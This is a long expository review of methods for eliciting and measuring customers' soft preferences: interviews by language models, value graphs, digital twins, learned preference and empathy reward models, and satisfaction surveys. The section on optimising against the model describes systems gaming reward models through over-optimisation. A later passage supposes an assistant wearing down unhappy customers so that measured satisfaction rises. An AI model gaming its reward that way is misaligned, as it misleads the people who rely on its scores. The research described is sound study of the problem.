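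Two other methods took more effort, but people still liked them. In one, participants started from a random holiday and changed one attribute at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find their least favourite. For 34% of participants, the best and worst holidays had something in common, such as camping. A weighted sum can't easily represent this, because camping can't have both the highest and the lowest part-worth of the three kinds of accommodation unless the person values all three equally.

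The other method used a cartoon face whose expression changed as the participant moved the mouse. The program recorded each expression as three numbers from −1 to 1, for pleasure, arousal (the intensity of the feeling) and dominance. The rankings it computed from these faces matched people's preferences less well than rankings from an ordinary scale. Pommeranz and colleagues blame their formula, which added the three numbers, so that an angry face (−1, 1, 1) and a pleasantly surprised one (1, 1, −1) both score 1. The faces contained information about people's rankings that the ordinary ratings lacked, but adding the numbers lost much of it.

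In a second experiment, 41 people rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of celebrities. They had to give a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a neutral answer, and could then add stars, a face and finally a written comment. They usually gave only the first answer. They gave more detail about things they owned or had an opinion on, and slightly more when they liked something than when they disliked it. Comments were the rarest response, partly because people could reach the text box only after completing every other step. Customers with a grievance have more reason to write than people rating songs, but a retailer that relies on comment boxes will probably learn little from customers with mild views.

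### Language models as interviewers

An interviewer can get answers from people who would leave a comment box empty, but Griffin and Hauser put the full cost of one interview at $1,000 to $2,000, mostly for the time of the staff who attend and analyse it. Language models make it practical to interview far more people.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They gave it a short description of what to find out and the questions and answers so far, and told it to write the question that would reveal the most. The model wrote questions and the participant answered them, one at a time, for five minutes. The participant then gave yes-or-no judgements on a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that the participant had said yes to each one.

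The 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Li and colleagues compared six ways of gathering information:

| Method | What the participant did | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about her preferences | All three |
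| Random examples | Judged real articles drawn at random | Articles |
| Varied examples | Judged real articles chosen to cover many topics | Articles |
| Invented cases | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up | All three |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions | All three |
| Open questions | Answered GPT-4's open questions | All three |

Li and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, and measured how far each method raised this score above what GPT-4 achieved with no information about the person. All three kinds of questioning by GPT-4 raised the score, although for email addresses only the invented cases did so by a statistically significant margin. Questioning gave better final predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Participants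 found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

Six out of ten is a weak result, and each group had only about 20 to 30 people. Yes-or-no questions helped most consistently. They beat written descriptions on every subject, though the difference for stealing bread could have been chance. So part of the benefit seems to come from having someone else think of the question, even when the answer is short. People also overestimated how complete their written descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their own taste in articles at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

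GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies have tried to improve the questioning. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains one component to ask useful questions and another to summarise the answers. It reports better results than earlier methods, but it used conversations generated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real people may behave differently. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) had models write summaries for users with hidden preferences. Success rates often approached 100% when users volunteered what they wanted, but were far lower when users only answered questions, so the hard part was finding out the preferences rather than acting on them. The paper notes that real users rarely keep volunteering their preferences.

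A conversation can also become as restrictive as a form. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a baseline questioner with instructions to ask how the user wants information presented and to offer answers on a scale, such as 1 for brief and 5 for very detailed. The questioner then passes a profile to a second assistant. Answers like these are easy to use, but a customer choosing between "brief" and "detailed" has little opportunity to say that she felt accused.

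Language models can follow up on what people tell them. In *LLMREI* (2025), a language model interviewed people about what they needed from new software, and about half of its questions depended strongly on earlier answers. Raters judged its communication skills slightly better than those of human interviewers, but the humans came from an earlier study, so the comparison is loose. People also differ in how they like to be questioned. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that responses to such questions seemed to vary more between people than between tasks, which suggests that one interview script will not suit all customers.

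*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) provides a more direct test for matters of taste. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 interviewed each of them about their tastes. Claude then used the interview and some of the person's ratings to describe qualities of photographs that might matter to them. Another language model scored every photograph on each quality. A statistical model combined these scores with the prediction of an image-recognition network trained on the same person's ratings.

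The average error on new photographs was 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for the network alone. This 2.3% improvement came partly from the interview and partly from what Claude learned from the ratings. The largest gains were on photographs that people gave the top rating. The system also made better predictions than other participants who read the interview summary and 255 of the person's ratings. When people rated the photographs again later, their new ratings differed from their first ones by more than the system's error, so some of the remaining error may be due to inconsistent ratings rather than stable tastes that the system missed. Interviews might add more at a returns desk, because no customer supplies hundreds of ratings.

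### From conversations to a graph of values

An interviewer can also ask what a person cares about in a situation, instead of which option she prefers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a procedure for this. (Edelman later co-wrote the proposal for thick models of value.) The paper defines a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, if it matters to her for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second check expresses a value.

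People seldom describe their values this way unprompted, so GPT-4 interviewed them. When a participant gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, about a time she had lived by the value, or about someone she admires and what that person would notice. A customer might begin with "refund first, ask questions later" and arrive at "whether they take my word before they ask for proof". GPT-4 then wrote a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until she was satisfied.

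To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the program drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. It then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values, so it can rank first without being the one most people named.

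Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons of the January 6 rioters. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the judgements contradicted each other. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's final position was fair. The procedure also scored higher on questions about trust and representation than one in which people vote on each other's statements.

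The arrows are harder to trust than the cards because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a majority may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Researchers could check this by showing other people a story that runs in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They also left training a model on the graph for later, so the trial measured what people thought of the process and its result, not whether they would prefer the replies of a system that used the graph.

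### Simulated customers

A company that uses a language model to interview customers may be tempted to have another model answer for them. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person would, based on information about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) builds a twin of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compares the twin's answers to new questions with the participant's own.

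*Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the underlying data, cites encouraging results from a 2024 project that built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins reproduced those people's answers to a general survey of social attitudes 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the twins would have matched 68% of the answers, not 85%.

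A twin can also score high on agreement while containing little information about the person it models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of correlation in a study of twins of 2,058 people. One compares a person's pattern of answers across many questions with her twin's. The other measures, for a single question, whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too. Suppose nearly all customers rate a fast refund at about 9 out of 10, courtesy at 6 and packaging at 2. A twin that always gives these averages would do very well on the first measure but could not show which customers care most about courtesy. Such a twin may be good enough for a retailer choosing one policy for everyone, but not for an assistant that adapts its tone to each customer.

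Some evidence suggests that simulation works less well for moral questions. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4 playing invented people. The elicitation methods that worked well with the simulated people generally also worked well with real ones for questions about articles and email addresses, but not for questions about stealing bread. However, the characters used for the moral questions were crudely described. One description read "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics", which gives little guidance on when to forgive a theft. A twin built from a long interview with a customer might do better, but a retailer has little reason to rely on its answers about tact or trust until someone has compared them with the customer's own.

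### Steering, invented reasons and the final score

Interviewers can influence the preferences they are supposed to discover. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing people GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a description. Similar proportions of the two groups said yes to each test case, so there was no sign that the questions had pushed people in a common direction. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a modest shift, and it could not detect opposite changes that cancelled out. GPT-4 also had no stake in the answers, whereas a retailer would. The retailer's assistant might ask "Would you mind a quick photo, to help us prevent fraud?", and many customers would agree out of politeness. Some of this influence would show up if a second interviewer used different wording with another group of customers.

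An interviewer can also record a fluent reason that has little to do with the customer's reaction, and the jam and poster experiments suggest that giving reasons can even change the preference. One participant who wrote a description for Li and colleagues said that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The best response is to test whether the transcript predicts the person's later choices, as Li and colleagues did. If it does, it is useful whether or not the reasons in it are the true causes. But their test had a weakness, because participants could reread their conversation while judging the new cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition where it conflicted with the conversation, but nobody could check whether they did. The values cards have not passed even this test, and a participant can sincerely endorse a well-written card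 that doesn't describe how she chooses.

Finally, someone has to turn the interview into a score. In Quality Function Deployment, the team mostly relies on its own judgement about which product features serve which needs. With 200 needs and 100 features, that can mean 6,000 judgements. Li and colleagues skip this step by letting a language model predict directly from the transcript, but nobody can see how much weight it gives to courtesy or speed. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the winning card for the situation and having people or a language model rate each reply against it. This keeps the criteria readable, although a rater still has to decide how well a reply meets them.

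A retailer can also use interviews only to find the attributes, then estimate their weights with a choice survey. If one customer in ten would mention fraud logging, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 interviewees will bring it up. The retailer can then use the survey to measure what customers would give up to avoid it.

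## Tests of models trained on human preferences for soft qualities

Interviews and choice surveys can only measure values that someone has described. A company with many past judgements, such as which replies customers liked, can train a model on the texts and judgements without anyone describing the values. Researchers have measured how much these models pick up that written criteria miss, and what goes wrong when another system maximises their scores.

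### Three models of the same judgements

The largest of these tests is the work by Spangher and colleagues that introduced the articulability gap. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made for their own purposes. Reddit users had voted on stories, editors had chosen articles for a homepage, and programmers had accepted or rejected each other's code. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals of votes, likes and similar reactions. Spangher and colleagues used them to build 42 tasks in which a model has to distinguish the texts people favoured from the others.

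Spangher and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The first uses only programs, which might check whether code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second adds written criteria, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. A language model scores each text on every criterion, and a further model learns how to combine the scores. The third, the full model, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and judgements. They trained it both with and without the criterion scores and report whichever version did better.

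Spangher and colleagues measure each model's success by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen text that people favoured a higher score than a randomly chosen text that they didn't. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect model gets 1. To find the share of predictable preference that the criteria account for, they subtract .5 from each model's AUC and divide the criteria model's result by the full model's.

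### One case: votes on short stories

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, users post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. Programs alone predict story popularity with an AUC of .609, programs and criteria together reach .665, and the full model reaches .792. Programs and criteria together therefore achieve (.665 − .5)/(.792 − .5), or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance.

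That figure may undervalue the criteria, because a model trained on raw text can rely on cues unrelated to quality. If popular jokes happened to end in a footnote mark, the model would learn to predict popularity from the mark. Spangher and colleagues searched for such spurious cues by shuffling the words of a text to see whether a criterion still separated popular texts from unpopular ones, comparing texts of similar length or date, and having a language model decide whether each suspicious feature reflected the quality of the work or only its circumstances. To check these methods, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the methods detected it.

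For stories, the researchers classed 70 cues as spurious and subtracted the part of the full model's score that those cues could explain. This lowered the model's AUC from .792 to .737 and raised the criteria's share to 70%.

It's debatable which AUC is the right one. Choppy paragraphs are among the strongest cues on the list, but some readers may enjoy them, and a check on paragraph structure is one of the best programs counted as legitimate in the study. The subtraction can also remove real quality, since a longer story may also be a better one. The criteria's AUC of .665 includes any help from the same cues. A more even comparison adds the cues to the criteria model. This raised its AUC only from .67 to .69, and adding the full model's score then raised it by a further .099. Most of the gap for stories therefore seems to come from something other than the cues on the list.

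The criteria might also have done better if the search had found more of them. To estimate what was missing, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method ecologists use for unseen species. In the last round of their search, 37% of the proposed criteria were new. The search had raised the AUC by .015, so they estimated that the undiscovered criteria would add about .015 × .37/.63, or .009. But adding criteria found by three other published methods raised the AUC by .038, to .703, so this estimate was far too low. Their final estimate of the highest AUC that criteria could achieve is .712, or .703 plus the .009.

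| Full model's AUC | Criteria's AUC | Share carried by criteria |
|---|---|---|
| .792, as trained | .665, criteria found | 57% |
| .737, spurious cues subtracted | .665, criteria found | 70% |
| .792, as trained | .712, estimated ceiling | 73% |
| .737, spurious cues subtracted | .712, estimated ceiling | 89% |

The paper's own figure for stories is 57%. This is correct for the models as trained, but it is the estimate least favourable to written criteria. Depending on which corrections one accepts, written criteria miss between a tenth and two fifths of what can be predicted about readers' votes.

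### Results in other fields

The next table gives one task from each field, before any subtraction of cues. The shares follow from the AUCs in the paper.

| Field | What the model predicts | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Share carried by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Votes on Stack Overflow answers | .638 | .710 | .728 | 92% |
| Law and policy | Whether an agency answers a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 | 88% |
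| Journalism | The BBC's most-read articles | .672 | .778 | .823 | 86% |
| Humour | Votes on jokes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Mathematics | Votes on answers at Math Stack Exchange | .575 | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Academia | How often others cite a paper | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Fiction | Votes on stories | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria such as whether a joke misdirects the listener before the reveal account for most of what can be predicted about people's preferences. Programs do less well, because recognising a misdirection requires interpreting the joke. In mathematics, programs that checked formulas and proofs hardly predicted which answer the person asking would accept (an AUC of .55 at most). A retailer could likewise find that a reply's correctness is a poor predictor of whether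 the customer liked it.

The evidence for a gap is weaker in most fields than it is for stories. When Spangher and colleagues subtracted spurious cues in 13 tasks, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three: votes on stories, citations of papers, and a task about public comments in which the difference was within the noise. They reasonably call the other ten uninformative because the subtraction penalises the full model so heavily, but that leaves two tasks with clear evidence by this test. In a less severe test on rewards people offer online for a good answer, the full model added .006 for programming questions and .013 for mathematics to what the criteria and cues achieved together. Both gains are tiny, though too large to be chance.

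### Experts, crowds and single customers

Criteria account for a larger share of the predictable preference in experts' selections than in crowds' votes. The contrast is clearest in fiction, where Spangher and colleagues found no gap between the criteria and the full model for the Wigleaf Top 50, a list of very short stories chosen by editors. But no model predicted that list well (the criteria reached .605 and the full model .593), so there was little predictable preference to capture. In academia the differences are small. Criteria account for 64% of the predictable preference in which papers a conference singles out, 61% in which papers it accepts, and 58% in how often papers are cited.

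Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to be larger when more people were judging (a rank correlation of .46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with collective tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for norms that a group shares but can't fully state. Experts may also have to defend their choices, which would push them towards reasons they can put into words. The study can't separate these explanations, because the number of judges mostly depends on the kind of judgement. An editor chooses alone or with a few colleagues, while upvotes come from crowds.

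The closest match in the data to a customer at a returns desk is a person who posts a question and marks one answer as accepted, because both judge replies to their own problems. On Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum, criteria account for about 88% of the predictable preference for accepted answers. On Math Stack Exchange the share is either 92% or 51%, because the paper reports the criteria model's AUC as .632 in one table and .574 in another. Such a wide spread within one task is a good reason not to apply any of these percentages to customer service.

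### When the two models choose different winners

To see how often each model would pick the wrong text, which a difference in AUC doesn't show, Spangher and colleagues took 523 writing prompts that had both popular and unpopular stories and compared the story each model scored highest. The full model chose a popular story for 73% of the prompts and the criteria model for 67%, compared with 54% expected from random choice. The two models chose different stories for nearly half the prompts. In 101 cases only the full model's choice was popular, and in 69 only the criteria model's was.

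The full model picked the accepted answer for 57% of Math Stack Exchange questions, and the criteria model did so for 50%. The two models were equally accurate on GitHub code changes. The full model was more accurate in 13 of 16 tasks, but several of those had too few groups to be strong evidence. The comparison for jokes, for example, used ten groups.

An improvement from 67% to 73% is worth having if a company sends thousands of replies a day, but the full model gives no reasons for its rankings. If the criteria model ranks a cold reply too high, someone can read the criteria, notice that none mentions warmth and add one. If the full model makes the same mistake, staff can only collect more judgements and retrain it.

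### What the gap leaves open

Two people read 50 of the texts with the largest gaps for each task and found that many were clearly written, contained a twist or seemed new. Although the readers could name these qualities, turning their descriptions into criteria closed very little of the gap. "Novel" is hard to apply as a criterion because the judge has to know what others have written.

Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. Better criteria or a better model would change its size. The study took its criteria from online guides and language models rather than having experts write them, and an experienced complaints manager might write better ones. The full model also misses some of what people agree on. For papers submitted to the ICLR conference, the average recommendation from half of a paper's reviewers predicts the final decision with an AUC of .881, compared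 with .777 for the full model.

The labels also describe shared taste, because a single vote total per story can't separate a reader's individual taste from noise. If half of a shop's customers want a brisk reply and half want a warm one, a model trained on totals will score both about the same and suit neither group. The study covers only text, and a model given only the reply may have no information about whether the customer got her refund.

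### Reward models for empathy

Some developers have tried to train models to talk with people who are upset, a task closer to handling a complaint than writing fiction or code is. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that what a person needs changes during a conversation. At each turn, their system writes a new scoring guide with weights for understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. A language model then scores each candidate reply, and the weighted total is the reward.

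Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer's first message is furious and the guide gives feelings a weight of 0.6, understanding 0.3 and moving forward 0.1. A warm apology with no next step might score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on these, for a reward of 0.70. When the customer later asks how to get her money back, the weights for feelings and moving forward swap, and the reward for the same apology falls to 0.30. A fixed weighted sum would give the apology the same reward both times.

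The system learned to write the guides by training on people's judgements. Annotators compared 2,800 pairs of replies from emotional-support conversations, with three people judging each pair. The system received a reward when its guide gave the higher score to the reply that most of the three preferred.

The test scores, however, come from language models acting as judges. On EMPA, a benchmark for empathy suited to the particular user, the better of two versions of the new method compares with the best earlier method as follows:

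| Judge | Best earlier method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1 | 83.5 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.1 | 95.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 |

All three judges rank the new method first, but the largest gain is more than four times the smallest. A smaller DeepSeek model supplied the training scores, so a DeepSeek judge may favour habits that the training encouraged, but that can't explain the even larger gain when Gemini was the judge. On another benchmark, EQBench3, the best version gained between 2.5 and 7.7 points. The ranking is therefore better supported than any claim about how much more empathetic the replies became. Agreement among language models also doesn't establish that an upset person would notice the difference.

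NatureSelect, which develops AI companions, went further in replacing human judgement. Its report, *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), argues that annotators can't fully take another person's perspective and would drift towards their own preferences. The company had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro infer what each user was like, write five replies graded from poor to excellent, and explain the grades. The conversation's original annotator checked the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies, and the empathy model learned to score the improved versions above the poor ones.

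The worry about annotators is sound, but this procedure replaces the annotator's guess about the user with a language model's, and the annotator's final check can reintroduce the annotator's own taste. The company says the trained model was far better than the model it started from and beat Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial rival. The company also designed the conversational test behind these claims, so they need independent confirmation. Asking the upset users to compare the replies would provide it.

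### Following one person's stated values

A company that knows a customer's preferences can include them in the reward model's instructions. To test whether this works, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, created 288 imaginary users by pairing each of 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, with each of 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or wordy. For each question, GPT-4o wrote replies that took opposite sides on a value, then rewrote them in different styles. The reward model had to pick the reply that suited the user.

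With no information about the user, the best model picked correctly 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements on values and four on style, it reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, it exceeded 99%. That last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which a strong model had chosen perfectly with the relevant statements. But the drop to 75% shows that extra true information about a person can make a model less accurate.

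When the user's values favoured one reply and the style she preferred favoured the other, the models tended to choose by style. Without instructions, they also leaned towards secular values and wordy, confident language. At a returns desk, a reward model with these biases might give a high score to a friendly reply that asks for proof, even if the customer's profile shows that she minds being doubted more than a cold tone.

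The users are synthetic and consistent, which makes the task easier than serving real people. The models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, and newer ones may handle long profiles better. A retailer can avoid some of the problem by selecting the relevant facts first, but it then needs a reliable way to decide which facts matter.

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show which qualities a reward model represents either. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested this by freezing each model and training a small classifier on its internal representations of replies, to see whether the classifier could tell, for instance, correct replies from incorrect ones. For a reward model based on Mistral 7B, the classifier's accuracy on correctness was 74.5%, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary Mistral model. On harmlessness it was 67.3%,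 compared with 68.6% for the ordinary model. Preference training can therefore improve how well a model represents one quality without improving another. None of the six qualities in their benchmark is social, so a retailer interested in tact would have to collect its own labelled replies and run the same kind of test.

### Learned models of product appearance

Marketing researchers had earlier trained models on something even harder to describe, the appeal of a product's looks. Carmakers have consumers rate new designs at "theme clinics", which can cost more than $100,000 each. In *Product Aesthetic Design*, Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko (2023) trained a model on images of 203 sport utility vehicles that consumers had rated and 180,000 images without ratings. It learned from the unrated images how cars vary in appearance, so it needed fewer ratings to learn which variations people like.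 Its predictions for new designs improved on a uniform baseline by 43.5% and were also better than those of conventional machine-learning models.

The model could generate designs as well as score them. Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko showed generated designs to consumers, who found them appealing. This check was important because a design made to score well might not have appealed to people.

A follow-up paper, *Generative Interpretable Visual Design* (Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar, 2025), used such a model to build a survey. The model identified visual features of watches that people can recognise and that vary separately, then generated pictures of watches that differed in one feature at a time. The researchers used these pictures in a conjoint study, which gave them part-worths without respondents having to describe what they liked about a watch. The photograph study by Abe and colleagues,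 which combined interviews with learned scores, has a similar aim for individual taste.

A similar test might work for tone. A retailer could generate versions of one apology that differ only in warmth and ask customers which they prefer. Keeping everything else constant is harder in a sentence than in a picture of a watch, because a warmer sentence often also promises more or admits more fault.

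### Optimising against the model

Most of these tests measure how accurately a model ranks texts or pictures, not how reliable its scores remain when a system searches for the highest one. A few texts or pictures will score highly because of errors in the model, and a wider search is more likely to find these. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of replies changes as a system is optimised to score well on a reward model. To avoid paying for large numbers of human judgements, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then had a system maximise the smaller models' scores. At first the replies also improved by the large model's standard. With more optimisation, they levelled off and then got worse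 by that standard, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced this decline.

In the simplest version, the system writes n replies and sends the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true gain follows d(α − βd), where d grows with the number of candidates:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and have to come from measurement. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the gains are:

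| Candidate replies | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

In this example, a retailer that generated 10,000 replies to each complaint would do slightly worse than one that generated ten. Its dashboard would show it doing better, because the reward model's score for the chosen reply keeps rising with the number of replies generated.

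Training a system directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model, doesn't remove the problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall when they trained language models this way to summarise posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Both studies used a model in place of human judges, so it remains uncertain where the peak would be for human readers.

Written criteria can fail in the same way. In another experiment on jokes, Spangher and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing criteria, so that the criteria would better separate popular jokes from unpopular ones. The average difference in score between the two groups grew from 1.44 to 2.10 points out of 10 on the 48 jokes used for the revisions, but it did not improve on jokes held back for testing. The revisions had moved towards "emotional truth" and away from puns,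 which suited those 48 jokes but not jokes in general. The set was very small, but a retailer that tunes its criteria on a few dozen memorable complaints would take the same risk.

Zhang and colleagues encountered the problem in their companion model. They trained a second reward model to tell human replies from machine-written ones. When they left out the preceding conversation, it learned surface features of style, and the companion model's replies sounded human but didn't fit what the user had said. Adding the conversation to the training data helped, as did mixing up user messages from different conversations, which made the reward model's scores depend on whether a reply made sense in context.

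Spangher and colleagues also looked at what might happen if a system optimised for either of their models. They had language models write stories for real prompts, added human stories, and ranked them all with both the criteria model and the full model. Averaged across stories, jokes and mathematics answers, the full model's top-ranked text was at the 71st percentile of the criteria model's ranking, and the criteria model's top-ranked text was at the 69th percentile of the full model's. They read this as a sign that selecting by criteria loses unstated taste faster than selecting by the full model loses the stated criteria. A two-point difference is weak support for this, and no human reader judged the generated stories.

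In the larger set of prompts from the same experiment, people wrote a quarter of the candidate stories. The criteria model ranked a human story first for 74% of the prompts, and the full model did so for only 55%. If readers prefer the human stories, the criteria model chose better here, although the full model had predicted readers' votes far better on the forum's own stories. The full model had learned from a forum's votes on people's writing, and those votes may be a poor guide to the fluent text that a language model produces in bulk.

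A company can test for this by asking people to compare the replies its system selects with those it would have sent without selection, and repeating the comparison as the system chooses from more candidates. For an assistant at a returns desk, the judges should be customers with a real complaint, since annotators who have lost nothing may be easier to please.

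## Satisfaction ratings in customer service

Companies already collect judgements from customers with real complaints when they ask them to rate a customer service conversation. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) examines a year of live chats about mobile phones on Samsung's American support site. After each chat, a survey asked, "How would you rate your overall satisfaction with the chat?" and offered five answers from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". This single rating covers everything that happened, including the outcome, the wait and the agent's manner. If the customer with the split boots gives two stars, the retailer can't tell whether she minded the delay or the request for proof. Like any single rating, hers is also a poor guide to anything that is hard to judge in isolation.

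Most customers don't leave a rating. Customers rated 16.2% of the Samsung chats and about 6% of the conversations in two data sets from 2026.

### Who answers the survey

A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the two groups differ. Say that 600 of a retailer's 1,000 returns customers are satisfied, and that satisfied customers answer the survey twice as often as dissatisfied ones:

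| | Customers | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Dissatisfied | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Satisfied share | 60% | | 75% |

The survey estimates satisfaction at 75% when the true figure is 60%. Surveying 100,000 customers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The true odds of satisfaction are 600 to 400, or 1.5, but satisfied customers are twice as likely to respond, which doubles the odds in the survey to 3. A retailer that knew the ratio of the two response rates could halve the survey odds and recover the 60%, but it can't learn that ratio from the ratings alone.

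A constant bias is less of a problem when ratings are used to optimise a system than when they are used to estimate the true level of satisfaction, because a policy that satisfies more customers still gets a higher score. A policy that changes who answers is a worse problem. If the assistant wears down unhappy customers until half of those who would have answered leave before the survey appears, only 20 dissatisfied answers remain. Measured satisfaction then rises to 86% without any customer being happier.

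Park and colleagues suspected that Samsung's dissatisfied customers were leaving chats without rating them. Among customers who did give a rating, the average was 3.79 out of 5, and 20.3% chose one of the two lowest options. The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers from the words and the pauses between messages. When they applied it to the unrated chats, it classed 54.5% of those customers as dissatisfied.

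That comparison sets customers' own answers beside a network's predictions, so the network's errors matter. The accuracy figures that Park and colleagues report imply that the network correctly identified about 82% of dissatisfied customers and wrongly classed about 20% of the others as dissatisfied. If non-raters had been just like raters, it would have classed about 33% of them as dissatisfied, well below the estimated 54.5%. At a true share of about 55%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the estimate is about right if the network's error rates are the same on unrated chats.

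That last condition is doubtful. Three people labelled 100 unrated chats, and the network's labels agreed only weakly with the majority label (Cohen's kappa of 0.30). The evidence that non-raters were less satisfied is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap. Customers in India, Canada and the United Kingdom responded at rates of 1% to 3%, far below the American rate, but gave similar scores. The response rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the bias.

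### Scoring the conversations nobody rated

Language models have made this kind of inference much easier. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score 8,880 support conversations from a single brand at one consumer-goods firm over 30 days. These included phone calls and chats with an automated assistant, and customers had rated 537 of them. Hong and Potteiger both work at Dimension Labs, which supplies the annotation platform they used, so this is not an independent test.

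The model read one transcript at a time, without seeing the customer's rating, and gave scores from 1 to 5 for five aspects. Hong and Potteiger compared these with the overall ratings that customers had left in the chat:

| Aspect scored from the transcript | Rank correlation with the customer's rating |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 0.65 |
| Outcome | 0.64 |
| Agent's handling | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.56 |
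| Customer's effort | −0.54 |

The model's overall score contains information about how customers felt. In a separate survey with about 80 usable answers, the score was within one point of the customer's rating 94% of the time. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always guessed 4 would be within one point of everyone who answered 3, 4 or 5.

Scoring separate aspects adds little information beyond the overall score. Overall satisfaction, outcome, the agent's handling and effort correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94. On the 284 chats where the model scored all five aspects, the overall score alone correlated with customers' ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.65 for all five combined.

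The score for the agent's handling is the most relevant to soft values. Hong and Potteiger told the model to judge courtesy, empathy, accuracy and follow-through separately from the product problem, but the resulting score still correlated at 0.84 with the score for the outcome. Customers who are treated well may usually also get what they came for, or the model may make the scores too consistent because it produces them all together. Hong and Potteiger say their design can't fully separate these explanations. Gelbrich and Roschk raised a similar worry about customers' own answers, since a full refund can itself seem friendly. Even a fully separate handling score wouldn't isolate tact, because it mixes courtesy with accuracy.

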